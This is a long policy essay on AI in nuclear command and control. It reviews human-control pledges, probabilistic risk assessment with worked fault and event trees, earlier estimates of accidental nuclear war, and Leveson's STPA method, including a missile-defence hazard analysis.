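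Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" as "profoundly wrong". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said AI would greatly help early warning and detection, and that the restriction should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The competitive argument for adopting AI is weaker than the safety argument. An advantage in logistics or planning does not make a warning more accurate, and fear of a rival's progress can lead to carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a theory in which both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries will take with AI in the nuclear domain. A commander who wrongly believes that a rival has better software might field a tool that he would otherwise have tested for another year.

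Depp and Scharre argue that without clear guidance on which uses of AI are acceptable, the United States could miss valuable ones or adopt AI in ways that weaken safety and deterrence.

### Catching unexpected behaviour

Supporters would first limit what the software may do. Depp and Scharre want the United States to renounce any system like Russia's Perimeter. Once activated, Perimeter reportedly uses sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack, then waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Its designers wanted to spare leaders a hasty decision, and supporters hope AI will do the same. Depp and Scharre reject this way of buying time because an accident could lead to a launch. They would strengthen the retaliatory forces instead.

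They would also keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and undersea vehicles that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a commander could send out a nuclear-armed drone as a signal and then lose contact with it. The US military lost contact with an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan in 2011, and Iran obtained it.

Where AI is acceptable, its output should describe only what it has detected. Depp and Scharre give the example of a model that looks for signs of missile fuelling. If it labels this "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong in context. This rule would have helped in the pipeline case, where the software labelled a hot plume "launch".

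Depp and Scharre also ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, just as it requires two kinds of sensor. This would address the shared-filter problem only if the two sets of training data really were separate.

Introducing AI gradually gives another chance to notice surprises. A command could run a new tool alongside the existing process for a year and compare their results, without showing the tool's output to decision-makers. If engineers connected the tool to the systems around it during the trial, they might also see a feedback loop between alarms and reported tension, unless the loop appeared only in a crisis.

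Cotton said that everyone who uses these tools must understand them, account for risk and "detect unexpected behavior". Depp and Scharre say an operator's job should not be to watch a machine for hours and step in when it fails, because people are bad at that. They want guidance on system design, training and procedures so that operators exercise judgement throughout, though how well people do this in practice is a separate question.

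Supporters can also build on the testing the military already does before fielding a system. But Cotton's call for research suggests he did not think existing knowledge was enough, and even careful tests may miss rare failures.

### What governments have promised

All of this assumes that people will keep control, and several governments have promised that they will. The promises differ in scope.

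In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest pledge of human control over nuclear decisions. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The pledge does not mention AI, so it applies to any technology. They also said they would continue to follow procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. A tool that shortened deliberation would conflict with that commitment even if a person made the final choice.

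The human-in-the-loop pledge in that year's US Nuclear Posture Review is worded similarly but also covers decisions to end nuclear use. McGuire recalls that when he proposed a pledge on AI in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and that it got into the review partly because they had more pressing concerns.

China has accepted something much narrower. When presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, included in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), uses the same phrase. A report by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*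 (2024), adds "instead of AI".

None of these texts mentions warning, intelligence or advice. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House senior director for arms control, considers it a win to get the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting, but he told ChinaTalk he "wouldn't call it an agreement."

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion. Congress sees opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early warning networks, improve planning and model how weapons function. It also urges particular care that AI does not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

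The second half is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three areas: how weapons systems function, how forces validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human actions. Congress did not extend that last principle to the information the president relies on to decide. The section also does not provide for inspections, reports or penalties.

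In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims that it ensures AI will strengthen human decision-making. The provision expresses that aim but contains no means of enforcing it.

| Commitment | Made by | What people must control | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
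| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
| Lima statements, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use | Not mentioned |

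Later US law deals with military AI more generally. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, the authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee of senior officials to develop policy on the risks of advanced AI. Draft versions of the fiscal 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement.

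### The final decision and the information behind it

Three days after the Lima meeting, Cotton told a Washington audience that STRATCOM would never have a "WOPR" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *STRATCOM Boss*, 2024). The WOPR is the computer that controls US nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*. His statement rules out a machine that launches missiles, but it does not settle how much a machine may influence the person who orders the launch.

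Suppose planning software scores twelve possible responses to a warning and shows the president the top three. The president chooses freely among them. If waiting for another radar report scored low, the president may not see that option. A person still makes the final decision, as the Lima statements require, but the software may have removed the best option. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the same effect in military command generally, where commanders judge what the algorithm has prioritised rather than unfiltered data.

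Human control of information could mean that an officer has examined the evidence behind any claim that would change the decision, and can explain it without relying on the software's summary. It cannot mean that a person checks every item, because no president could read everything and staff officers have always filtered options too. Depp and Scharre raised the problem of human control in 2024 when they asked whether it would be acceptable for a person merely to deliver an algorithm's recommendation to attack, a question they left for the Pentagon to answer.

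### Whether the pledges are enough

Critics object that nobody can verify these pledges. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a model inside a warning program. Few states would let a rival study the network that carries their launch orders, and even if inspectors saw the code, an update could change it the next day. Vaddi acknowledges that each country keeps secret how it integrates AI into its military. Russia, which has the most automated system known to the public, has joined none of the commitments in the table.

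Supporters reply that a pledge can be useful without inspections. Vaddi values the Lima statements as evidence of shared intent. Depp and Scharre argue that official policy also sends a signal inside the military, where engineers can design new systems to comply with it. States also have a reason to keep the pledge, since an accidental launch would invite retaliation. These are reasonable arguments for the pledges as a first step, but they are less reassuring about a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

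The other objection is that human control of the final decision does nothing about errors made earlier in the process. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, raised a version of it in July 2026 in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He warned that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans that support them. He also quoted Correll as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help the command interpret vast streams of data. Correll did not say that any of this software was part of NC3, but indirect integration does not require it to be.

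Supporters can point out that the 2022 pledges already cover "informing" a decision, and that limited roles for AI, independent models and trained operators are meant to catch upstream errors. These safeguards are sensible, but the pledges do not require them. In 2024, Depp and Scharre said the next step was for the Pentagon to spell out what a human in the loop means for nuclear systems, doctrine and training. In a June 2026 reassessment, they welcomed China's statement as a valuable first step, but called progress among nuclear-armed states "modest" and said much work remained. The Pentagon may have written classified guidance, but outsiders cannot judge it.

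Depp and Scharre also see value in writing human control into law, so that a later administration could not drop it without Congress. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defence. A similar law would protect the launch decision, but it would not cover an image model that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. The assessment framework in the fiscal 2026 act might cover such a model if the assessors also trace where its output goes.

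## The case for calculating and capping the accident probability

A government could honor its commitment to human control and still launch nuclear weapons by mistake if the person who gave the order believed a false warning. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, therefore want states to commit to a result instead of a procedure. States would agree on the highest annual probability of an accidental launch that they will accept, for example 1 in 10,000,000. Analysts would then estimate the probability for a particular combination of AI and other systems. If the estimate exceeded the agreed limit, the state would have to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen the checks around it.

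The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains it with a skydiving example, in which the regulator requires a parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the designer choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device. Requiring a human in the loop is like requiring a rip-cord. The mechanism may be a good one, but requiring it does not establish how often it works.

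According to Saltini and Pan, the United States and China could accept the same ceiling on the accident probability even though their command systems differ, and the ceiling would not go out of date when a new kind of model appeared.

### How the calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing accident sequences and estimating how often each would occur. It mainly uses two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees.

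A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. Suppose a command uses two programs to check threat reports automatically, and the check fails only if both miss an error. The diagram joins the two misses with an AND gate. If each program independently misses one error in ten, the check fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An officer's check might fail because she never opens the source data (0.03) or because she opens it and misreads it (0.02). An OR gate joins these, and the probabilities add up to 0.05.

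An event tree starts with a triggering event and works forwards through the safeguards. Saltini and Pan sketch one that begins when an AI system fabricates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the error automatically. If they do not, operators may catch it by checking the source data from the early-warning system. If the operators also miss it, staff draw up strike recommendations from the false data. The leader's decision is included here as a final safeguard. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented.

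| Stage | Chance that the stage fails | How often an error gets this far and past it |
|---|---|---|
| AI fabricates threat data | – | once in 10 years |
| Automatic check | 0.01 | once in 1,000 years |
| Human check | 0.05 | once in 20,000 years |
| Leader's decision | 0.001 | once in 20 million years |

The annual frequency of a launch is therefore:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00000005

That is 5 in 100,000,000, or half the proposed ceiling. Suppose officers come to trust the software and usually accept what it reports, so that the human check fails half the time. The result rises to 5 in 10,000,000, five times the ceiling. The state has kept its pledge of human control, because the software is the same and a person still makes the decision. But an accident is now ten times as likely, and anyone who had done the calculation would know it. The command could then make officers look at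 the raw radar data, or improve the automatic check until it missed only one error in 1,000.

The ceiling applies to the total from all triggering events, so this one sequence would account for half of it. Meeting the ceiling would not eliminate the danger. If all nine nuclear-armed states stayed exactly at the ceiling for a century, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be about 1 in 11,000.

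### From missiles to reactors

Fault trees, one of the main tools of PRA, came from nuclear weapons, although Saltini and Pan present PRA as a lesson from power stations. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman I, an American ICBM. A Boeing engineering guide gives the same year and adds that Boeing then applied the technique to Minuteman. Ericson (1999), a history of the method, credits H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates their work to about 1961, but the accounts otherwise agree. A Minuteman contract required a fault tree to determine the probability of an inadvertent launch.

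This history weakens the objection that nuclear weapons are too unusual for such methods. But a launch control system consists largely of equipment with parts that engineers can test and count. Success with Minuteman therefore does not show that the same methods can estimate the probability that an intelligence summary will mislead a president.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study brought the method into civil regulation, using fault trees and event trees to estimate how often reactor accidents would release radioactive material. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Fault trees* credits the study with formalising the fault tree as part of a risk assessment. Until then, regulators had mostly required redundant safety features against accidents they could foresee, without asking how likely each accident sequence was. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission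 to expand its research on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and in 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using the results in regulation.

Saltini and Pan also say that by 1986 the commission had defined a measurable benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) describes this number as a guideline that the 1986 policy statement only proposed for further study. According to a background paper from the commission, the policy's agreed goals were qualitative, for instance that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of individual members of the public. In 1993 the commission's staff concluded that the numerical guideline would be stricter than the goals it was supposed to express, and they advised against further efforts to define a large release. Regulators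 have since used other measures, such as the frequency of a large early release.

The precedent is still useful, but it shows how hard it can be to turn a safety goal into a number. Here the difficulty would be defining "accidental". Suppose that during a conventional war a president orders a strike because an AI summary wrongly reported that the enemy was fuelling its missiles. The order is genuine and the weapons work as designed. Saltini and Pan's event tree implies that this should count as an accident, since false data caused it. A government might call it a deliberate decision based on poor intelligence. If states adopted that narrower definition of an accident, the ceiling would not cover most of the ways in which AI outside NC3 could contribute to a launch.

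Reactors also have a regulator that can inspect them and withhold a licence. A nuclear-armed state would calculate its own risk from secret data, and its rivals would have little reason to believe the result. Saltini and Pan argue that detailed rules about AI are extremely hard to verify. That is true, but a probability is no easier to verify unless the state reveals the data behind it.

### Earlier estimates

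Researchers were estimating the probability of a mistaken nuclear war decades before anyone proposed putting language models near NC3. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reviewed several attempts. In Bereanu's model, the American and Soviet systems were connected in a ring, so a false alarm in the American warning system triggered an American launch, which triggered the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. In another, by Sennott and Crissey, retaliation became automatic if staff took too long to resolve an alarm.

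Marsh objected that such models left out the people at NORAD and the actual decision process. Bereanu's result followed almost entirely from leaving people out, whatever failure rates he used. In Marsh's own model, which included them, accidental war was "not very probable" under launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning, a policy of firing on earlier and weaker evidence.

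In the same year, *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four policies, ranging from waiting until warheads land to launching on warning. For each policy, it proposed a way to calculate the probability that the United States would strike by accident and the probability that it would be unable to respond to a real attack. These are numerical versions of "never" and "always". Saltini and Pan's ceiling covers only accidental strikes. A state could meet it by switching off its warning system and destroying its launch codes, which no nuclear-armed government would do. Each government would also set a limit on the probability of failing to respond, probably in secret, and might resist any ceiling on accidents that conflicted with that limit.

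The most detailed of these models, in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch because its leaders mistakenly believed that the other had attacked. The paper calls this "inadvertent" war, which is close to what Saltini and Pan call an accidental launch, and uses "accidental" only for launches that no leader ordered.

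The fault tree follows NORAD's procedures. A signal from one kind of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. War follows if a false alarm reaches that level and the president decides to launch. During a crisis, a one-sensor alarm that nobody resolves in time may also lead to a Missile Attack Conference.

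Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. For each route to war, they multiplied the yearly rate of alarms by the probability of each further failure the route required, then added the resulting rates. If the total is x launches a year, the chance of at least one launch in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

An appendix by Barrett and colleagues gives some of the inputs. The averages for the leader's decision follow from the probability distributions they chose.

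| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-sensor alarms in the US | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that a second sensor confirms | none or two a year | the same figures |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | the Cuban Missile Crisis and a few lesser alerts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches on a top-level false alarm in calm times | average 1/3 | one case, Russia's response to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 |
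| The same chance in a crisis | average 1/2 | no cases |

The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the leader must decide depends heavily on the time available. Barrett and colleagues put this chance at e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes before the decision and y is the average number of minutes staff take to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5. For an apparent ICBM attack on the United States during a crisis, the most likely w is about 20, which leaves 0.3% of alarms unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the most likely w is 3.25, which leaves 40% unresolved.

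The same formula shows how PRA could account for a benefit from AI. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the proportion of alarms unresolved in the submarine case would fall from 40% to 16%. This would be a real gain only if the software saved the time without removing a check.

### What the estimates are worth

Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs from their ranges. The average chance of inadvertent war was 0.02 per year, and the median was 0.009. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.0002 and 0.07, so the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average halved to 0.01 and the range became proportionally wider, from 0.00001 to 0.05.

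All of these figures exceed Saltini and Pan's ceiling. The median of 0.009 is 90,000 times as high, and even 0.0002 is 2,000 times as high. Either the estimates are badly wrong, or the existing American and Russian systems would fail the test even without new AI. Saltini and Pan might accept the second conclusion, since they hold nuclear-armed states responsible for preventing accidents whatever technology their systems use, but it creates a problem for their proposal.

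They derive the ceiling from a broader goal, that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If current risk is high, the two standards can conflict. A tool that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% would meet the broader goal but leave the state 10,000 times over the ceiling. Rejecting the tool would keep the risk at 1%. It would make more sense to limit the risk that AI adds and set a separate timetable for reducing the total.

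There are good reasons to distrust the absolute numbers. The alarm data end in 1983, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that NORAD has withheld such data since the mid-1980s. They also assumed that Russian systems work much like American ones. Marsh warned that the number of Missile Display Conferences had risen partly because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviets were testing more missiles and the criteria for calling a conference had changed, so the count is a poor measure of how often the system errs. Barrett and colleagues think they probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but they also say the failures they left out could make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

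History can't settle the matter either. By their calculation, 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95% confidence, only models with an average risk above 8% a year. An annual risk of 2% and one of 1 in 10,000,000 are both consistent with the record.

The weakest input is the probability that the leader acts on a false recommendation, which is one in 1,000 in the event tree for fabricated data. If it were one in three, as in Barrett and colleagues' calm-time average, the result would be about 170 times the ceiling instead of half of it. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. In 1995 Russia's president considered a response and did not launch, which is compatible with both. Under the statistical rule that Barrett and colleagues used, the average would fall to one in 1,000 only after about 1,000 refusals in a row.

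The model is more useful for comparing policies, because some of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison and their errors partly cancel out. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. If each country secretly lowered its alert level half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.005.

Analysts could compare a decision chain with and without an AI tool in the same way. This works less well if the tool changes one of the doubtful inputs, for example by making a leader more confident in a warning. In Barrett and colleagues' model, halving the number of false alarms cuts the risk by less than half, because they inferred how often officers reject alarms from past rejections, and fewer alarms provide less evidence of rejection. This effect is statistical, but officers in a real command centre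 who rarely see a false alarm may also be more inclined to believe the next one.

### Ranking uses of AI

Calculating a full event tree for every AI tool in or near NC3 would take enormous effort, so analysts need a way to choose which tools to examine first. They could use Saltini's framework to assess each model together with where it is used and its safeguards. She wants researchers to sort uses of AI by risk and set thresholds for the dangerous ones.

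Training and war games rank near the bottom. Saltini thinks a model's tendency to invent things could even help there, because staff would practise on unexpected situations. The early-warning image model she describes, which has no separate check, belongs near the top. Saltini and Pan likewise classify strike recommendations as high-stakes and more efficient communications as low-stakes.

Saltini gives no formula for weighting the framework's factors, so an analyst could rate an accurate model with poor human oversight above or below an erratic model with excellent oversight. Her threshold is also stricter than the numerical ceiling. She writes that an AI failure "should never result in catastrophic consequences", whereas any ceiling above zero allows some chance that it will. "Never" works better as the design principle that no single AI error should be able to lead to a launch without several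 further failures. The ceiling would then limit the chance that all of those failures happen together.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a way to estimate risk when there are few failure records. Their method is for general-purpose AI and its risks to society, not for nuclear command. Assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can affect, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would not be credible.

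Broad bands reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they make a precise ceiling difficult to enforce. Suppose each of the four numbers in the event tree could be about three times too high or too low, a band one order of magnitude wide. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true result could be anywhere from 5 in 10 billion (1/200 of the ceiling) to 5 in a million (50 times the ceiling). Errors in opposite directions would usually partly cancel, but an estimate of half the ceiling would still not show that the system met it.

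### Software does not wear out

PRA works best on parts that fail at a steady rate. Among the causes of past false alarms, Barrett and colleagues list a faulty computer chip and training tapes that someone loaded at the wrong time. Engineers can estimate how often chips fail. With the tapes, the computers may have processed their input correctly, and the error lay in what people had fed them. Borning (1987) asked whether a computer failure in either side's warning system could start a nuclear war.

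A rule-based program repeats its error whenever it receives the same input, so its failure rate is the rate at which that input occurs. Engineers could estimate this rate from satellite records for pipeline fires that look like missiles, but not for an adversary's forgeries.

If a crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year and lasts about three weeks, a random false alarm has only about a 1 in 850 chance of happening during one. An adversary can make that overlap much more likely by waiting for a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assumed that nuclear terrorists would not deliberately time an attack to coincide with a crisis, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

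Learned models are even harder to assess. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can analyse a power grid by combining the known failure rates of generators, lines and transformers, but they cannot divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates. Developers also retrain models and release new versions, so a failure rate measured in March may not apply in June. Many nuclear regulators require power stations to update their risk models when the plant changes. A command could similarly treat every new version of an AI model as a new component and repeat the calculation. This would partly solve the problem, but it would slow down updates, including security fixes.

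### Safeguards that fail together

The event tree multiplied the failure rates of its safeguards, which is correct only if each rate is the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If the officer checks fabricated data by reading a summary from the model that fabricated it, her chance of missing the error could be 0.9 instead of 0.05, and the result would be nine times the ceiling.

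PRA can handle this kind of dependence. An analyst can use the higher conditional probability, or add the shared model to the fault tree as a single cause that makes both checks fail. But the analyst first has to know that the checks share a model, and suppliers may not disclose that two products use the same underlying one.

A crisis can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during a crisis the AI fabricates threat data once a year instead of once in ten years, hurried officers miss half of the errors that reach them, and the leader acts on one false recommendation in ten. The launch rate during the crisis would be 10,000 times the peacetime rate. Crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis would take up only about 0.1% of the time, but they would contribute about 6 in 10,000,000 a year, six times the ceiling. An analyst who applied peacetime failure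 rates to crises would approve the system. Barrett and colleagues calculated the risk for calm periods and crises separately, and any test of compliance with a ceiling should do the same.

Saltini and Pan do not want to rely on the calculation alone. They would keep defence in depth, as reactor regulators have, by layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time.

### Sequences that nobody has listed

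Adding up the known accident sequences gives only a minimum for the total risk, but showing that the risk is below a ceiling requires a maximum. Suppose analysts list every sequence they can think of, and the probabilities add up to 5 in 100,000,000. If they have missed one that would occur once in a million years, the true risk is more than ten times the ceiling, and nothing in their calculation would reveal the mistake.

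This is the most serious objection to the proposal, because Cotton asked specifically about unexpected behaviour. The tree would include a feedback loop between a warning program and an intelligence program only if somebody had already thought of it. Barrett and colleagues' model also starts with signals of an attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's later paper for the US research organisation RAND, includes conflicts that begin when a country mistakes an event for a provocation. AI errors in intelligence or conventional planning could matter more in those cases.

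*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for frontier AI in general, the main obstacle is that analysts cannot list the catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and the two groups would repeat the process. Insurers already do something similar for terrorism in the US, where they have had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the street corner, time of day and wind speed.

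A nuclear command could divide the work in the same way, with officers and engineers inventing sequences and separate analysts estimating their probabilities, so that nobody judged the plausibility of their own story. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical argument that repeating this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, but they do not claim it can remove the uncertainty. Some events would remain unimagined, so the total probability would still be a minimum. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and feedback without assigning probabilities, might add sequences to the list, but it could not show that the list was complete.

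### If the number proves impossible to find

Saltini and Pan admit that PRA is hard to apply to human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, which make up much of a nuclear decision. They want the United States and China to lead research into how to quantify these risks and into the limits of each technique. They concede that states may find it infeasible to calculate the risk with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable probability is too high. Even then, they think the effort would have been worthwhile because it would have revealed that promises of human control are inadequate.

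That conclusion goes slightly too far. If nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that human control is enough, but it still might be. Trying to calculate the risk would be useful because it would force analysts to write down what they do not know. In the event tree for fabricated data, they would need the failure rate of the human check and the chance that a leader acts on a false recommendation. Researchers can measure the first in exercises with trained officers, but they have no comparable way to measure what a president would do with a few minutes left and a convincing report of an attack.

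## The case for analysing control relations instead of component failures

A fault tree traces an accident back to failures, so it is of little help if nothing failed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that accidents today are as likely to come from flaws in a system's design as from broken components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed even though its legs and software both did what their requirements specified. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. Under its requirements, the software treated these signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

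Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so a system can be unsafe even when every component is perfectly reliable. A nuclear example would be the warning and intelligence programs that drive each other's readings upward.

### Why checking the parts is not enough

Engineers have traditionally handled a complex system by dividing it into parts, studying each part and combining the results. This works for weight, because an aircraft weighs as much as all its pieces together. According to Leveson, it works for safety only under four conditions:

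- the parts operate independently
- they behave the same way alone as they do together
- they do not form feedback loops
- analysts can study their interactions two at a time

A decision chain that contains AI could break every one of these assumptions. The warning and intelligence programs are not independent, and they form a loop. An officer who studies radar data carefully in a test may only glance at it once a tool supplies a summary. The AI filter may pass one test with the satellite and another with the radar, but all three together can produce a false confirmation.

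Leveson goes further and says that the older techniques do not work on today's software-intensive systems. That is too strong, since analysts can add an interaction to a fault tree once they know about it. Her argument is more convincing when applied to finding interactions, because a fault tree gives analysts little help with ones they have not already thought of.

### Controllers, feedback and process models

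Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or machine that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about the results. An officer who orders a radar to search a patch of sky is a controller, and the radar's report is feedback. A controller can also control other controllers. STRATCOM sets procedures for its officers and receives their reports, and the Pentagon does the same for STRATCOM.

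A controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its picture of the current situation and of how the process works. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while a program's consists of stored data and the assumptions that engineers built in. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The lander's software, for example, had registered a touchdown while the spacecraft was still in the air. Similarly, a pilot who believes that a friendly aircraft is hostile may shoot it down, even if his radio, radar and missile all work.

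To prevent a mistaken nuclear launch, analysts would need to work out how a president could come to believe a false warning and what feedback would correct that belief in time.

Analysing control relations is useful whether someone caused an error deliberately or by accident. In Leveson's account of Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, it made the control system register the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, so the system kept speeding them up until they wore out. A safeguard such as direct access to raw radar data could protect an officer against both forged and mistaken reports.

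### The steps of STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this theory into a procedure, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide into four steps:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
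3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller omits it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. Find scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep the list of hazards short and to leave causes out of it. "A satellite gives a false alarm" would be a poor entry because it directs attention to satellites. "Leaders believe in an attack that is not happening" is better because it also covers errors that arrive through intelligence reports. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain. In this case, the system must prevent leaders from forming that false belief.

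### The missile defence analysis

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on the country's missile defence system shortly before deploying it. The system, which destroys incoming missiles by hitting them with interceptors, combined ship-based sensors, early-warning radars, command software and the interceptors themselves. Many of these components came from separate programmes. Each programme had worked on its own safety, but connecting the components created new risks. The analysis focused on the risk of launching an interceptor by mistake.

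*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the work with a fictional system because the agency could not publish the real control structure. In the fictional system, a fire control computer receives warnings, directs a radar and prepares instructions for the interceptors. A launch station passes these instructions on and runs the launch sequence, but it rejects them until it has received a command called Fire Enable. This command removes a barrier to launching but does not launch anything by itself.

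The analysts filled in a worksheet for each command. For Fire Enable, it gave these results:

| What happens to Fire Enable | Could it contribute to a mistaken launch? |
|---|---|
| The computer omits it | No, because the station cannot launch |
| The computer sends it without a threat | Yes, because the station will accept launch instructions |
| The computer sends it too early | Yes, because other mistakes have longer to cause a launch |
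| The computer sends it too late | No, because this only delays a launch |
| It arrives out of order with Fire Disable | Yes, because the station may stay enabled |
| It stops too soon | Not applicable, because it is a single message |

Omitting the Fire Enable command counts as safe only because the analysts were looking for mistaken launches. In a real attack, the omission would leave the country undefended, and Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a concern for the mission. The worksheet therefore covers mistaken launches but not failures to launch when needed. An analysis of nuclear command would have to include both hazards, or it would recommend safeguards against a mistaken launch without recording how they might block an authorised one.

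The analysts next looked for ways the station could become enabled without a threat. Leveson reproduces three of their scenarios.

One involves tracks that never become inactive. The computer sends Fire Enable when an operator enters a command called Weapons Free and the system has at least one active track (a record of an object that might be a missile). The software can make a track inactive if the radar has not seen the object for a set period, the predicted time of impact has passed, or an interceptor has hit the object. Operators can switch off each of these three rules, and the designers had not considered what would happen if somebody switched off all of them. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely. If an operator later entered Weapons Free by mistake, the computer would send Fire Enable immediately, even with nothing in the sky.

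This scenario requires an operator's mistake but no component failure. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) recommends changing the software to handle the missing case. Telling operators not to switch off all three rules would be a weaker remedy, because somebody will eventually do it anyway.

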